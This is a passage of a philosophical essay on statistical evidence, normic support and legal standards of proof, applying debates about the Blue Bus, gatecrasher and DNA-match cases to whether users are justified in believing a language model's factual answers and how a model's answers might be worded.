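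Evidence gives a claim normic support if, given that evidence, the claim's falsity would need more explanation than its truth. Bruce's evidence gives normic support to the claim that the background is blue, but the owner's does not.

In this sense, something can be normal without being frequent. In Smith's example, roadworks delay Tim day after day, but without them he would always get home by six. It can still be true that Tim normally gets home by six, because something interferes whenever he is late. The red background is far rarer than Tim's late arrivals, but it isn't abnormal.

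Smith also defines normic support using possible worlds, which he ranks by how normal they are rather than by how closely they resemble ours. Evidence *E* normically supports a claim *P* if *P* is true in all the most normal worlds where *E* is true. In the most normal worlds where Bruce seems to see blue, the background is blue. But a world where the computer picks the red number is as normal as one where it picks any other.

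### Witnesses, buses and tickets

Even if Blue Bus owned 90% of the buses, the bus in the accident could just happen to be another company's. But if a witness wrongly says that it belonged to Blue Bus, there must be some reason, such as a grudge or a Blue Bus logo on another company's bus. The lottery is like the market share case, because some ticket has to win and no ticket's win needs more explanation than any other's.

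This account handles misleading testimony better than sensitivity does. A lying witness's report that the bus was blue still normically supports that claim, because the lie explains why the report is false. Smith concludes that a court can apply the test to the evidence it has, without first knowing whether the company is liable. He also thinks that the logo in the Hertz case normically supported the claim that Hertz owned the truck, and that putting a figure of 90% on this evidence did not weaken that support.

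Further evidence can remove normic support. If the witness admits that she is prone to color hallucinations, a false report from her no longer needs more explanation than a true one. Smith's *More on Normic Support and the Criminal Standard of Proof* lists three ways to explain false testimony. The speaker may be insincere, their senses or surroundings may have misled them, or they may have spoken on inadequate evidence, such as odds alone. A hearer has normic support for a claim if they have no evidence for any of these explanations and no separate evidence against the claim.

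Smith proposes that a verdict should require normic support, a condition courts could combine with a probability threshold. He sees a reason to keep the threshold, because a claim can have normic support and still be fairly improbable. For example, many things can distort an eyewitness's memory, and it may be quite likely that one of them did, even if nobody has evidence of which. Similarly, if a language model's search tool breaks for a month, most of the dates it gives may be wrong, and every error will have an explanation. A user who hasn't heard about the fault could still have normic support for each date, much as someone who doesn't know about the roadworks expects Tim by six.

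### Fifty claims in one answer

Closure under conjunction is the principle that someone who may believe each of several claims may also believe all of them together. The lottery paradox shows that this principle, which seems obvious, conflicts with the threshold view.

Suppose a fair lottery has a million tickets and exactly one winner, and the threshold for justified belief is 99%. A person is then justified in believing that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on for every ticket. By closure, they are justified in believing that no ticket will win, though they know that one will. Defenders of the threshold view usually give up closure. Smith keeps it and denies that the odds justify believing that any particular ticket will lose.

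Normic support obeys closure because if *P* and *Q* are each true in all the most normal worlds where the evidence holds, then their conjunction is also true in all of those worlds. The same reasoning applies to any finite number of claims.

Suppose a user asks a model for a history of the two states' fishing disputes. The answer contains 50 independent claims, each 98% likely to be true. The probability that all of them are true is 0.98^50, or about 36%. Even an answer with 35 such claims would be more likely than not to contain an error. But if each of the 50 claims has normic support, so does the claim that the whole answer is correct. If normic support is enough for justified belief, the user is justified in believing that the answer is free of errors even though there is a 64% chance that it contains one.

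Smith, in *Between Probability and Certainty*, is prepared to accept results like this, because he thinks people may sometimes be justified in believing things that are very unlikely on their evidence. The usual example is the preface paradox, in which an author has good evidence for every statement in a book but expects, from experience with other books, that this one contains a mistake somewhere. On Smith's account, an error in any particular statement would need an explanation, while the evidence of an error somewhere is only statistical. The author is therefore justified in believing the whole book, but not in believing that it contains a mistake.

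This has some merit. A user who believes every claim in the answer but refuses to believe that they are all true seems to be withdrawing something they have already accepted. People also need to reason from many premises at once, for example when they add up 50 years of catch figures.

Still, the drawback is serious. A user who knows the probabilities would believe that the answer is entirely correct while thinking that it probably isn't. If they published 100 such answers as free of errors, they could expect 64 of them to contain errors. Adding a probability threshold, as Smith suggests for courts, would prevent this, but only by giving up closure, because with a threshold of 95% each claim would pass but the whole answer would fail.

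### One known mistake

In *Justification, Knowledge, and Normality*, Littlejohn and Dutant argue that closure creates a problem even without statistics. In their example, a patient reads out a long series of letters during an eye exam, and each letter looks perfectly clear. The doctor then says the patient made exactly one mistake, without saying where.

Smith's answer to the preface paradox doesn't help here, because the evidence of a mistake is the doctor's testimony, which has normic support of its own. The patient's beliefs about the letters and the belief that one of them is wrong can't all be true, so on Smith's account they can't all be justified. Smith could hold that only some of the beliefs about the letters are justified, because of differences in normality that the patient can't detect, or that the patient is no longer justified in believing what any particular letter was.

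The example also applies to the model's answer. A fact-checker tells the user that exactly one of the 50 claims is false. If each is equally likely to be the false one, each is still 98% likely to be true. But a mistake in any one of them is now as normal as a mistake in any other, so none has normic support. The user would go from being justified in believing all 50 claims to being justified in believing none, even though the probability of each claim hasn't changed.

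A defender of Smith can reply that the fact-checker has made the answer like a lottery with 50 tickets. Littlejohn and Dutant's other example raises a problem for this reply. An informant tells a judge that exactly one of the people the judge convicted over many years was innocent. By the same reasoning, the judge should stop believing that any particular one of them is guilty. The case against each would then be no better than the case against a prisoner in the yard, even though each trial had its own witnesses and evidence.

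Littlejohn and Dutant also find that the account can permit odd beliefs that they think nobody can justifiably hold. Suppose the user's evidence normically supports the claim that the treaty dates from 1887, but not the claim that the user knows this. The user then reads Pritchard's argument and learns that people can't gain knowledge just by trusting a model. The account now permits the user to believe "The treaty dates from 1887, but I don't know that it does".

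They would define knowledge in terms of normality, and justification in terms of knowledge. On one version, a belief is justified if it is probable enough that the believer is in a position to know it. The user could then believe each of the 50 claims without believing that all of them are true, even after hearing from the fact-checker. This means giving up closure, which they think is the right choice.

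### Matches by chance

DNA database cases can be used to test whether Smith's account fits what courts do. In *State v. Toomes*, a Tennessee case from 2005, the only evidence of who had committed a rape was a match that police found by searching a database. The chance that an unrelated person would match was between one in 5 billion and one in 185 billion, and the appeal court held that the evidence was enough to convict. On Smith's account it would not be enough, because two people could share a profile by coincidence, however small the chance, and the coincidence would need no further explanation.

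Di Bello argues in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support* that this reasoning would rule out most of the evidence that identifies defendants. Two people might have fingerprints that an examiner can't tell apart, and an innocent person might look just like the criminal. If the possibility of coincidence removes normic support from a DNA match, it should also remove that support from fingerprints and eyewitness identifications.

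Smith concedes the point about fingerprints found through a database. In 2004, four FBI examiners matched a print from the Madrid bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, who spent two weeks in detention before Spanish police found another suspect whose prints matched. But Smith thinks Di Bello is mostly wrong about eyewitnesses. A bystander's description of a slim man of medium height with a thin moustache could fit many people. But a woman who was having dinner with her brother when he attacked another diner could not identify the wrong man by coincidence. If she were wrong, she would be lying or deluded, or an impostor would have taken her brother's place.

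Many witnesses fall between these two. They have never met the defendant but say they recognize him, and they can't say exactly how. Smith holds that their testimony gives normic support unless cross-examination reveals that they are relying on features many people share. This is less convincing than the case of the sister, because the support then depends partly on the court not having found out what the witnesses are relying on.

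Di Bello finds a similar paradox in DNA evidence. Before cross-examination, a false match could be due to a mislabeled sample or a plot to frame the defendant, so it seems to need an explanation. If the lawyers rule out every such cause, a false match could only be a coincidence, and the match loses its normic support just when the case against the defendant has become stronger. Di Bello proposes assessing normic support relative to the information available and counting a coincidental match as an explanation.

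Smith mentions another way to relax the account, though he doesn't adopt it. Evidence gives a claim approximate normic support if there would very probably be some special explanation were the claim false. False DNA matches are much more likely to come from laboratory errors, contamination or similar problems than from coincidence, so a database match would meet this condition. The prison yard statistics still wouldn't, since an innocent defendant would just be the one prisoner who took no part.

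### A risk score and a DNA match

Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023), in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions*, apply the account to two computer programs. COMPAS estimates how likely a convicted person is to commit another crime by comparing them with people who have similar histories and characteristics. An American judge relied partly on its score in sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Schmidt and colleagues classify the score as bare statistical evidence, because someone with a high score who never reoffends may just be one of the people in the comparison group who don't.

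By contrast, suppose a convict's mother says that he has been getting into harder drugs and more trouble with the law for years. If he then stopped committing crimes, we would look for a reason, such as a religious conversion or a stable relationship. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that her statement can normally support a prediction. This doesn't show that mothers predict crime more accurately than COMPAS, which the paper says is right about 65% of the time.

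The other program, TrueAllele, analyzes DNA. In 2012 police arrested Martell Chubbs for a 1977 murder after a database search linked him to DNA from the scene. TrueAllele calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable if the DNA was his than if it came from an unrelated Black person. Schmidt and colleagues start with odds of one in 800,000 that the DNA was his, based on the number of Black men in California at the time. Multiplying the two figures gives odds of about two trillion to one.

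Those odds depend heavily on the software, and its owner keeps the code secret. Another company had earlier estimated that one Black person in 10,000 would match by chance. With that figure, the same calculation gives odds of 80 to 1 against Chubbs being the source. Schmidt and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that TrueAllele's figure is right.

They disagree with Smith about what follows. They think the match normally supports the claim that Chubbs left the DNA because this is by far the best explanation of the match. If he left it, his DNA accounts for both the profile from the scene and the one in the database. If he didn't, another man with a matching profile did, and two unrelated chains of events produced the match by an enormous coincidence.

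They add that this works only when the probabilities are extreme. If the chance that someone else left the DNA were 5%, they think a coincidence would explain the match about as well, and the match would be bare statistical evidence. But the two chains of events would be just as separate at 5% as at one in two trillion. The difference therefore seems to depend on the size of the probability, which brings the account closer to the threshold view. Schmidt and colleagues leave open whether this kind of support reduces to probability.

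The language model that answers "Scotland" because an engineer is named MacGregor resembles COMPAS. A model that gives a treaty's date because it learned the date from documents about the treaty is more like TrueAllele, which examines a trace of the event itself.

### The student at the bullfight

Blome-Tillmann's example in *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox* suggests that bare statistics can sometimes give normic support. A thousand people attend a bullfight, but only 300 have paid, and anonymous opponents of bullfighting claim responsibility in flyers for the gatecrashing. The organizers sue Luis, a 22-year-old political science student. They show that 86% of people his age disapprove of bullfighting, as do 83% of people who have studied the social sciences or humanities.

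If Luis bought a ticket, we would want an explanation for why he went, such as that his sister was fighting that day, but if he gatecrashed as a protester, nothing more needs explaining. The statistics therefore seem to give normic support to the claim that he gatecrashed, but a court still shouldn't find against him. Blome-Tillmann thinks errors in the usual examples need no explanation because someone picks a person or ticket at random, not because the evidence is statistical.

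A defender of Smith could answer that some students like bullfighting and Luis may just be one of them. Another of Blome-Tillmann's examples is harder to answer. Climate change threatens 98% of insects but not the bark beetle. Anyone who learns this will want to know why, presumably because a species' vulnerability has biological causes, so an exception should have a biological cause too.

Suppose a model correctly dates 98 of 100 famous treaties because each date appeared many times in its training data. A mistake about one of them would then call for an explanation. A user who knows why the model's success rate is high may therefore have more evidence than the rate itself.

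On the explanationist view, what matters is whether the truth of a claim would best explain the evidence, not whether its falsity would be abnormal. If a Blue Bus bus caused the accident, that would explain why the witness named the company, but not the company's market share. Schmidt and colleagues prefer Smith's account because of examples like this one: someone sees Nancy absorbed in a book in a café at 11:45. The sighting is evidence that she was there at noon, but her being there at noon can't explain an earlier sighting. An explanationist might reply that she had settled down to read, which explains both the sighting and her being there at noon.

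Explanationism fits the treaty example well. The user has to ask whether the model produced "1887" because the states signed the treaty that year or because 1887 is a typical year for such treaties. If the second explanation is as good as the first, the answer doesn't justify the belief.

### Do a model's errors just happen?

One can argue that a false answer from a language model needs no special explanation. It is odd for a person to state a precise date confidently with no evidence, so when someone invents a treaty's date, we expect to hear that they were joking or trying to impress someone. Many models do this routinely as a result of their training, since pretraining produces errors about rarely mentioned facts and the usual tests reward guessing. Once the user learns that the model had no record of the treaty, its error about this particular date needs no further explanation, just as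 a particular lottery ticket's losing needs none.

The argument is much weaker for well-documented facts. If a leading model gave 1920 as the year the Treaty of Versailles was signed, its developers would look for a cause, and they would expect to find one more specific than that models sometimes get dates wrong. The prompt might have led the model to give the year the treaty came into force, or a search might have returned a bad page.

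So the verdict varies by question, but the random draw complicates it. Even if a model gives "1919" a probability of 0.999, about one run in a thousand will print something else, and that error needs no more explanation than the red background on Smith's computer. On a strict reading of the account, then, no answer that software draws at random would have normic support, just as no DNA match from a database search does. This can't be right if a newspaper that occasionally misprints a number gives its readers normic support.

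Approximate normic support avoids the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 100 of 10,000 famous dates wrong, and that 95 of these errors come from bad sources, misleading prompts or confusion between treaties. The other five come from the random draw alone. A wrong answer about a famous date is then 95% likely to have a special explanation. Suppose also that the model gets 2,000 of 10,000 obscure dates wrong, and that 1,700 of these are guesses. A wrong answer about an obscure date is then only 15% likely to have a special explanation. On these figures, "1919" has approximate normic support and "1887" doesn't. If the model had found the treaty's date on an archive's website, an error would again need a cause, such as a misprint on the page or a mistake in reading it.

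### What users learn about errors

Someone who has never heard of hallucinations might think that a wrong date from a model needs as much explanation as one from an encyclopedia. Whether this gives the newcomer normic support depends on whose idea of normality counts. Schmidt and colleagues hold that what is normal can't depend on what a particular judge finds normal, because a biased judge could then dismiss women's testimony by assuming that women often mislead courts. By the same reasoning, a newcomer's ignorance doesn't make invented dates abnormal. A newcomer who later learns about hallucinations therefore discovers that the answer "1887" never had normic support.

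This reading makes it harder to judge from one's evidence whether one has normic support, and being able to judge this was one of the account's main advantages over sensitivity. However carefully the newcomer examined the answer, they might not discover that it lacked support. On Di Bello's version, which takes into account the available information, the newcomer could have normic support at first and lose it after learning how models fail. That seems fairer to the newcomer, but it makes support easier to have when one knows less.

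Errors can be frequent without being normal, as the roadworks example shows. Tim's neighbors may come to expect him late, but each delay still has a cause that interferes with his usual journey. Whether a model's invented dates are like this depends on what it usually does when it has no record of the date. A wrong date is normal if the model usually guesses, but means that something has gone wrong if it nearly always declines to answer. A user who knows that the model nearly always declines can look for the cause, perhaps by checking whether the same two states signed a more famous treaty in the year it gave.

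## Is a high probability of being right enough?

If a high probability were enough for justified belief, nobody would need to settle what is normal for a language model. Suppose a test on thousands of minor treaties shows that a model is right about dates 97% of the time. On the threshold view, a user who knows this and is given the date "1887" is justified in believing it, whether or not an error would need an explanation.

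Backes (2019), in *Epistemology and the law*, defends a version of this called the Lockean view, which adds that the more probable of two beliefs is the more justified.

This addition has an odd result for the two models asked about a Victorian engineer. One model had no record of the engineer and answered "a man", which was 99% likely to be right. The other answered "Dudley", which came from a record but was only 90% likely to be right. On the Lockean view, the user has more justification for believing the first answer than the second. A defender of the view can accept this, because the user already had the justification for believing that the engineer was a man before asking, and none of it came from the model.

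It is harder to say where the threshold lies. If it is 0.6, someone is justified in believing that a die they haven't looked at did not land on 5 or 6. If it is 1, people are justified in believing almost nothing. Any threshold in between leads to the lottery paradox.

Legal probabilists apply the same idea to courts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they typically set the threshold just above 0.5 for ordinary civil cases and at about 0.95 for criminal ones. They suggest 0.75 to 0.8 for "clear and convincing evidence", the standard a US court may require before committing someone to a hospital against their will. They use these numbers to explain what the standards do, and don't expect jurors to calculate. A higher threshold means fewer wrongful convictions and more wrongful acquittals, and a threshold of 0.5 gives the fewest expected errors overall.

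On this view, the injured person in Blue Bus should win. Some probabilists call the reluctance to accept this a bias, and point to research on how often eyewitnesses are mistaken.

### When statistics are all there is

In *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, Krauss argues that statistics alone should be able to decide a case. Krauss starts from the presumption that courts should give all relevant evidence the weight it deserves. Throwing out accurate evidence harms crime victims and injured people. Philosophers usually object that even accurate statistics lack something necessary for knowledge or belief. Krauss replies that nobody has shown why a trial needs the missing feature.

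Courts already rely on statistics in cases where no other evidence could exist. When several companies sold the same harmful drug and a patient couldn't tell whose pills she had taken, courts made the companies pay in proportion to their market shares. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo*, workers at a meat plant sued over unpaid time spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Nobody had timed each worker, so the court let the workers use average times.

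Krauss considers extending the market-share rule to a rodeo watched by 1,000 people, only 499 of whom paid. If tickets cost a dollar, the organizers have lost $501. If the statistic were enough to win against any one spectator, they could sue all 1,000 and collect $1,000. Charging everyone about fifty cents would recover the right total, but the 499 who bought tickets would then have paid about $1.50 for a one-dollar ticket. Nothing similar is possible with a prison sentence.

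Ross (2021), in *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence*, takes the more moderate position that statistics alone are sometimes, but not always, enough for a verdict. Ross imagines that women commit 99.9% of thefts of game consoles, and that a console disappears when only one man and one woman could have taken it. Ross argues that the statistics aren't enough to convict the woman, because courts that kept convicting women on this basis would be oppressing them as a group. As an example of statistics being enough, Ross describes an Irish case in which the only evidence was a DNA profile that an unrelated person had a one-in-a-billion chance of sharing. The judges held that this could support a conviction.

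Ross thinks statistics make people uneasy because the chance of error is easy to picture, whereas it tends to be harder to see in a witness's story. Public unease can be a good enough reason to acquit the prisoners in the yard, since such cases are rare and acquittals would do little harm. Acquitting whenever DNA is the only evidence would do much more harm, because many people would get away with sexual assault when the victim couldn't describe the attacker.

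Ross's *Legal Proof and Statistical Conjunctions* adds more statistical evidence to the Blue Bus case. The Blue Company runs 75% of the buses on the route and the Red Company runs the rest. The bus that hit the pedestrian left marks from a brand of tire used on 90% of blue buses and 5% of red ones, and lost a hubcap of a kind found on 96% of blue buses and 2% of red ones. The odds that the bus was blue start at 3 to 1. The tire marks multiply them by 18 and the hubcap by 48, which gives 2,592 to 1 if tires and hubcaps vary independently. Ross finds it hard to believe that the pedestrian should still lose because all the evidence is statistical.

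The example is persuasive, but it doesn't show that market share alone is ever enough. The bus left the tire marks and the hubcap at the scene, so Thomson could count them as individualized evidence even though a court needs percentages to interpret them.

### Reliable answers without reasons

Process reliabilists can count a user's belief that the date is 1887 as justified even if the user has never heard of the test that found the model 97% accurate. On the Lockean view, that user's belief is justified only if their other evidence makes the date probable enough.

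Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that models come close to the reliabilist standard but lack reflective justification, which requires access to the reasons a claim is well founded. Hila describes models as reliable transmitters of information that people have already justified. People can't check most of what they believe either. Commuters cross a bridge without knowing any structural engineering, but they depend on engineers who can explain and revise the standards for bridges. Hila worries that if experts also accept correct answers without understanding them, fewer people will be able to explain and revise such standards.

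The description of models as transmitters is out of date, since GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the unpublished physics problems described earlier. Hila could still say that physicists need to understand a solution before it adds to their knowledge. But the physicists themselves had made mistakes on some of those problems, so reflection does not guarantee a correct answer.

A user can also have reasons to believe a model's answer even if the model has none. Hila says that people who can't assess a claim should assess its source, and a user who has read a good test of the model on minor treaties has done that. The loss of understanding that Hila fears would harm a profession or a society over time, but it is no reason to doubt that the treaty dates from 1887.

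### Knowledge and relevant possibilities

The philosopher Sarah Moss holds that legal proof always requires knowledge. This seems too strict for civil courts, which often find only that a claim is more likely than not. Moss answers that a credence, or degree of belief, can also be knowledge. On her account, a civil court must know that the defendant is *probably* liable, and a criminal court must know that the defendant's guilt is beyond reasonable doubt.

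A court that knows Blue Bus runs 90% of the buses also seems to know that the bus was probably blue. Moss has to deny this to exclude the market-share evidence. As Krauss objects, Moss also gives no good reason to think defendants have a right to a verdict based on knowledge. The model jury instructions Krauss quotes from several US courts require a claim to be more likely true than not, and don't mention knowledge.

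Moss's idea may suit language models better. A user who has read the test results could know that the treaty *probably* dates from 1887 without knowing that it does.

The philosopher Georgi Gardiner thinks proof must rule out every relevant possibility of error, and that a possibility can be relevant without being probable. To believe that a carton contains milk, a shopper may need to rule out that it is cream, but not that a prankster filled it with paint. The statistics about the prison yard can't rule out that the defendant is the one prisoner who stayed out of the attack.

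The obvious possibility with a language model is that it made the answer up. A high success rate makes this unlikely but doesn't rule it out, whereas a page from the archive would show that the date has a source. The account depends on when this possibility is relevant. If it is relevant to every answer, because everyone has heard of hallucinations, then users can't justifiably believe a model even about Einstein's birthday. If it is relevant only to obscure questions, users have to know which questions are obscure. *Evidence, Risk, and Proof Paradoxes* argues that no current account based on knowledge or justification, including this one, meets all the requirements for a solution, and recommends looking at values instead.

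In *Legal Burdens of Proof and Statistical Evidence*, Gardiner also makes an argument about values, asking what a court could say to an innocent person it had convicted on statistical evidence. If its only answer is "you win some you lose some", Gardiner thinks the court has wronged that person, because a mistaken conviction should at least result from something having gone wrong.

### Do lessons about courts apply to belief?

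In *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, Enoch, Fisher and Spectre extend their earlier objection to courts valuing knowledge for its own sake. They argue that courts also shouldn't accept extra errors for the sake of justification, certainty or any other status a belief can have. They compare knowledge to entertainment in a classroom. A teacher has good reason to be entertaining if it helps students learn, but the learning is what matters. Likewise, if seeking knowledge makes verdicts more accurate, the accuracy is what matters.

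Moss replies that people can know only what is true, so a rule against convicting without knowledge can't increase the number of innocent people in prison. Enoch and colleagues answer that a legal system can only tell jurors to *try* to convict on knowledge. Jurors who try will sometimes fail, and whether they make fewer mistakes than other jurors is a question for research.

Ross defends the use of epistemology in criminal law in *The Foundations of Criminal Law Epistemology*. Criminal courts hold people to account, and society has to be able to accept their judgments as legitimate. Ross concedes that, for this reason, the only theories relevant to criminal law may be those that take account of how ordinary people think about knowledge. If so, ordinary people's discomfort with statistics could matter in court even if it rests on a mistake about evidence.

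The treaty user isn't designing a legal system, so it matters more whether we can learn anything about belief from cases about courts. The philosopher Clayton Littlejohn argues that we can. If we could reasonably believe that a prisoner from the yard is guilty, there would be no principled objection to punishing him. But we shouldn't punish him, so we can't reasonably believe he is guilty.

Backes replies that we may believe that the prisoner is guilty and still object that punishing him would be unfair. When police obtain evidence illegally, for example, a judge may be fully justified in believing that a defendant is guilty and still have to acquit. Backes suggests that we owe it to defendants not to convict them if the verdict could easily be false, because a conviction affects their lives so much. We have no similar duty to a treaty when we form beliefs about it.

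This reply seems right, and it removes much of the legal argument against the threshold view. It doesn't apply to the lottery, where there is no defendant to treat unfairly. But most people in the surveys described earlier thought the odds could justify believing a ticket had lost. The threshold view is therefore more plausible for belief than for verdicts.

### A solvent and a treasurer

Suppose a language model outputs two claims, that acetone boils at 56°C and that Nora, the treasurer of a small charity, committed fraud. Tests show that the model is right 97% of the time about each kind of claim. On the Lockean view, a user with no other evidence is equally justified in believing both, but most people would be much more hesitant to believe the claim about Nora.

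One reason is the harm a mistake would do. A wrong boiling point may spoil the user's experiment, but a false accusation harms someone who took no part in the conversation and may never find out. Another reason is that believing Nora committed fraud normally involves blaming her. Buchak argues that we should blame people only if we believe they did wrong, and that a high credence that they did isn't enough.

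How the model arrived at the claim matters too. A chemist who can't find a measured boiling point may estimate it from those of similar compounds, which is good practice as long as the chemist calls it an estimate. But if a model generates an accusation against Nora because many of its training texts describe treasurers who stole, she is being blamed for what other people did. Chiao describes a "powerful intuition" that showing something to be true of many people just like you is very different from showing it to be true of you.

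Chiao doubts that this intuition can support a general objection to algorithms in court. He compares a program that recommends detaining someone before trial because of their age, sex and alleged crime with a judge who does so because of the person's demeanor, drug use and lack of a steady job. The judge generalizes from other people as much as the program does, and nobody has tested the judge's generalizations. This criticism of the judge is sound, but it doesn't make either decision fair to someone who would have come to court.

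The philosopher Renée Jorgensen, who used to publish as Renée Bolinger, thinks that believing something about a person because of their race can be unjustified as well as morally wrong. On Jorgensen's view, people need more justification for accepting a claim when a mistake would do more harm. When people rely on generalizations about a group, their mistakes repeatedly harm that group.

Jorgensen also proposes that verdicts should be resilient, meaning that further evidence is unlikely to overturn them. An accusation based on what treasurers tend to do isn't resilient, since a clean audit of Nora's accounts could undo it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that being sure no more evidence could ever turn up in the prison yard case doesn't make convicting a prisoner any more acceptable. So a lack of resilience can't be the only problem with statistical evidence.

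A model that bases its answer on a court judgment under Nora's name isn't relying on statistics about her group. But the judgment may be against someone else with the same name, and a 97% success rate for people in general is weak evidence of the model's accuracy for people with common names.

### Acting without believing

A user could avoid the dispute about belief by holding a high credence in an answer and acting on it without believing the answer outright. Ross gives the example of someone who finds a confidential file about a new neighbor. According to the file, DNA evidence makes it 999,999 in a million likely that he committed a series of murders. Anyone who read this would refuse to give him a spare key, whether or not they believed outright that he was guilty. Ross argues that individuals can hedge in this way, unlike courts, which have to reach a verdict.

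Hedging still requires decisions, and the right one depends on the costs of two possible errors. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is right. Let *W* be the cost of acting on it if it is wrong, and *M* the cost of not acting on it if it is right. Each cost is measured against the best thing the user could have done. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*)*W*, and the expected cost of not acting is *pM*. Acting is better when

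(1 − *p*)*W* < *pM*, which is the same as *p* > *W*/(*W* + *M*).

Legal probabilists use the same rule for verdicts. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 0.9.

Suppose the treaty user is sorting scanned documents and can file this one under 1887 or leave it in a folder for undated papers. Filing it under a wrong date will add 30 minutes to someone's search later, and leaving out a correct date will add 10 minutes. These numbers and those in the next example are invented. The threshold for filing is 30/40, or 0.75. With a credence of 0.97, the expected delay is 0.9 minutes if the user files the document under 1887 and 9.7 minutes if they leave it undated, so they should file it. Checking the date with the archive isn't worth doing if it takes 15 minutes.

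Suppose that someone in pain asks a model whether a common painkiller is safe to take with their heart medicine. The model's answer is yes, and the user's credence is again 0.97. If an hour of pain counts as a harm of 1, a night of needless pain is a harm of 10, and taking an unsafe combination is a harm of 2,000 on average. The threshold is then 2,000/2,010, or about 0.995, so the user shouldn't take the pill on the basis of that answer. Taking it has an expected harm of 60, compared with 9.7 for going without.

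If calling a pharmacist carries a loss of 1 and the pharmacist is always right, calling is better than either option unless the expected loss from taking the pill is below 1, which requires a credence above 0.9995. An easy check can therefore make it unreasonable to act on an answer that would otherwise have been good enough.

These examples are also a problem for a fixed threshold for belief. If the threshold is 0.95, the user is justified in believing that the pills are safe together but shouldn't take them, which sounds odd. If the threshold rises with the stakes, a merely curious medical student is justified in believing the model, but the patient, with the same evidence, is not. A user who holds only credences doesn't have to choose between these results.

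The compromise works less well for Nora. Suppose a charity is looking for a treasurer and could easily hire somebody else. Rejecting Nora if she is honest might do the charity 1 unit of harm, and hiring her if she is dishonest might do it 10. If the charity counts only harm to itself, it should avoid her when the probability of fraud is above 1/11, or about 9%. If it also counts the harm a false accusation does to her, say 29 units, the threshold rises to 30/40, or 75%. If many charities ask the same model and get the same false answer, she could lose her career even though nobody believed outright that she was a fraud.

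### If users could never simply believe

Someone who never believes a model outright has to keep every question open. Ten separate yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and nobody can keep weighing all of them. People normally avoid this by treating some matters as settled and reasoning from there. A historian who believes the treaty dates from 1887 can then ask why the two states signed it so soon after a dispute in 1885.

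Littlejohn thinks that attitudes such as resentment make sense if we believe that someone did wrong, but not if we merely think it very likely. If a reliable model correctly told a charity's donors that its treasurer had stolen their money, they could donate elsewhere, but they would need other evidence before they could properly resent her.

It would be hard to rule out believing language models without also ruling out believing encyclopedias and newspapers. Few people have seen a test of their encyclopedia or newspaper as good as the imagined test of the model on treaties. If 97% accuracy in such a test can't justify belief, people need some other reason to believe those sources.

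The compromise also depends on memory. To keep a credence of 0.97 in the date, the user has to remember that it came from a model and roughly how reliable the model was. People often remember a fact but forget where they learned it. Months later, the user may recall only that the treaty dates from 1887, and will then believe it outright without having decided to.

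## How should a model present its factual claims?

A user has no basis for a credence of 0.97 in the date 1887 unless something shows how much confidence the date deserves. Few users have seen their model tested on minor treaties, so most can judge only by the wording of the answer.

The four accounts of evidence are mostly about courts and knowledge, and they include no rules for wording a chatbot's answers. The recommendations below are derived from them.

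If evidence should be sensitive, meaning that it wouldn't have existed had the claim been false, a model should show the source its answer depends on. A user who knows that the model took a treaty's date from an archive's page can ask whether the archive would have listed another year if the states had signed in another year. But a model might produce "1887" from its weights and then look for a page that agrees. The page could still be good evidence for someone who reads it, but the link wouldn't show what the answer depended on.

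If a belief should be safe, meaning that it couldn't easily have been false, a model should decline to answer when its answer is unstable. Software can ask the model the same question several times in different words and return "I don't know" if the answers differ.

On Smith's account, if a belief is justified, an error in it should call for an explanation. When a model picks a date because it is typical, an error calls for no explanation, so the model should label the date as a guess from what is typical. The label keeps the user from mistaking the guess for a report, though it doesn't make the guess any better supported. A witness who never saw the accident should likewise admit that she is going by what most buses in town look like.

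On the threshold view, only the probability matters, so the model should state a confidence that matches how often it is right.

These recommendations can conflict. The model that called a Victorian engineer "a man" without any record of him was 99% likely to be right. On the threshold view, it could state this without qualification, but on Smith's account it should add that the claim is based on the profession as a whole. An answer that repeats a misprint copied by a hundred websites can have a source, high confidence and consistency across repeated queries, and still be wrong.

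### One date in four wordings

Suppose a user asks when the two states signed their fishing treaty. The model could answer in any of these ways:

- "They signed it in 1887."
- "They signed it in 1887, according to the official gazette", with a link to the scanned page.
- "1887. I'm about 90% confident."
- "I have no record of this treaty, but most fishing treaties in that region date from the 1880s."

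An unhedged answer encourages the user to believe it outright. Whether it justifies that belief depends on when the model gives unhedged answers. If the model nearly always declines to answer when it has no record of the fact, an unhedged answer is some evidence that it has one. If it uses the same tone for everything, the tone is no evidence, and the user can rely only on what they know about the model's success rate.

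When the model links to the gazette, a user who opens the link and reads the date on the scanned page can believe it on the gazette's authority, like the lottery player who reads the winning numbers in a newspaper. The model's own reliability then hardly matters, because it has only helped the user find the source. A user who doesn't open the link has two claims from the model instead of one, that the year was 1887 and that the gazette gives that year, and the model could have made up both.

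An answer that a model gives with "90%" attached justifies a credence of about 0.9, provided that the model's 90% answers are correct about nine times in ten on similar questions. On the threshold view, it also justifies outright belief if the threshold is below 0.9. For Smith, whether it justifies belief would depend on what the 90% is based on.

The answer stating that the model has no record does not justify any belief about the exact year. If the generalization is true, the user can believe it and think it fairly likely that this treaty is also from the 1880s. The user gets less from this answer than from the others, but learns where to start looking and that looking is worthwhile.

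Each wording fits a different situation, so a developer can't use one everywhere. "I have no record" is false if the model learned the date from dozens of documents. That wording is easiest to use accurately when the system has just searched an archive and found nothing, since the software can detect an empty result. A model without search has to rely on internal signs of familiarity, which often don't affect the answer, as the Polish models' confident errors about athletes showed.

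### Does a percentage turn an answer into a statistic?

One might worry that a model which adds "about 90%" turns something like an eyewitness's testimony into something like a market share.

Giving a confidence figure doesn't change the kind of evidence a claim rests on. An eyewitness who says she is 90% sure the bus was blue is still reporting what she saw, which someone who relies on the blue bus company's market share can't do, even if he gives the same figure.

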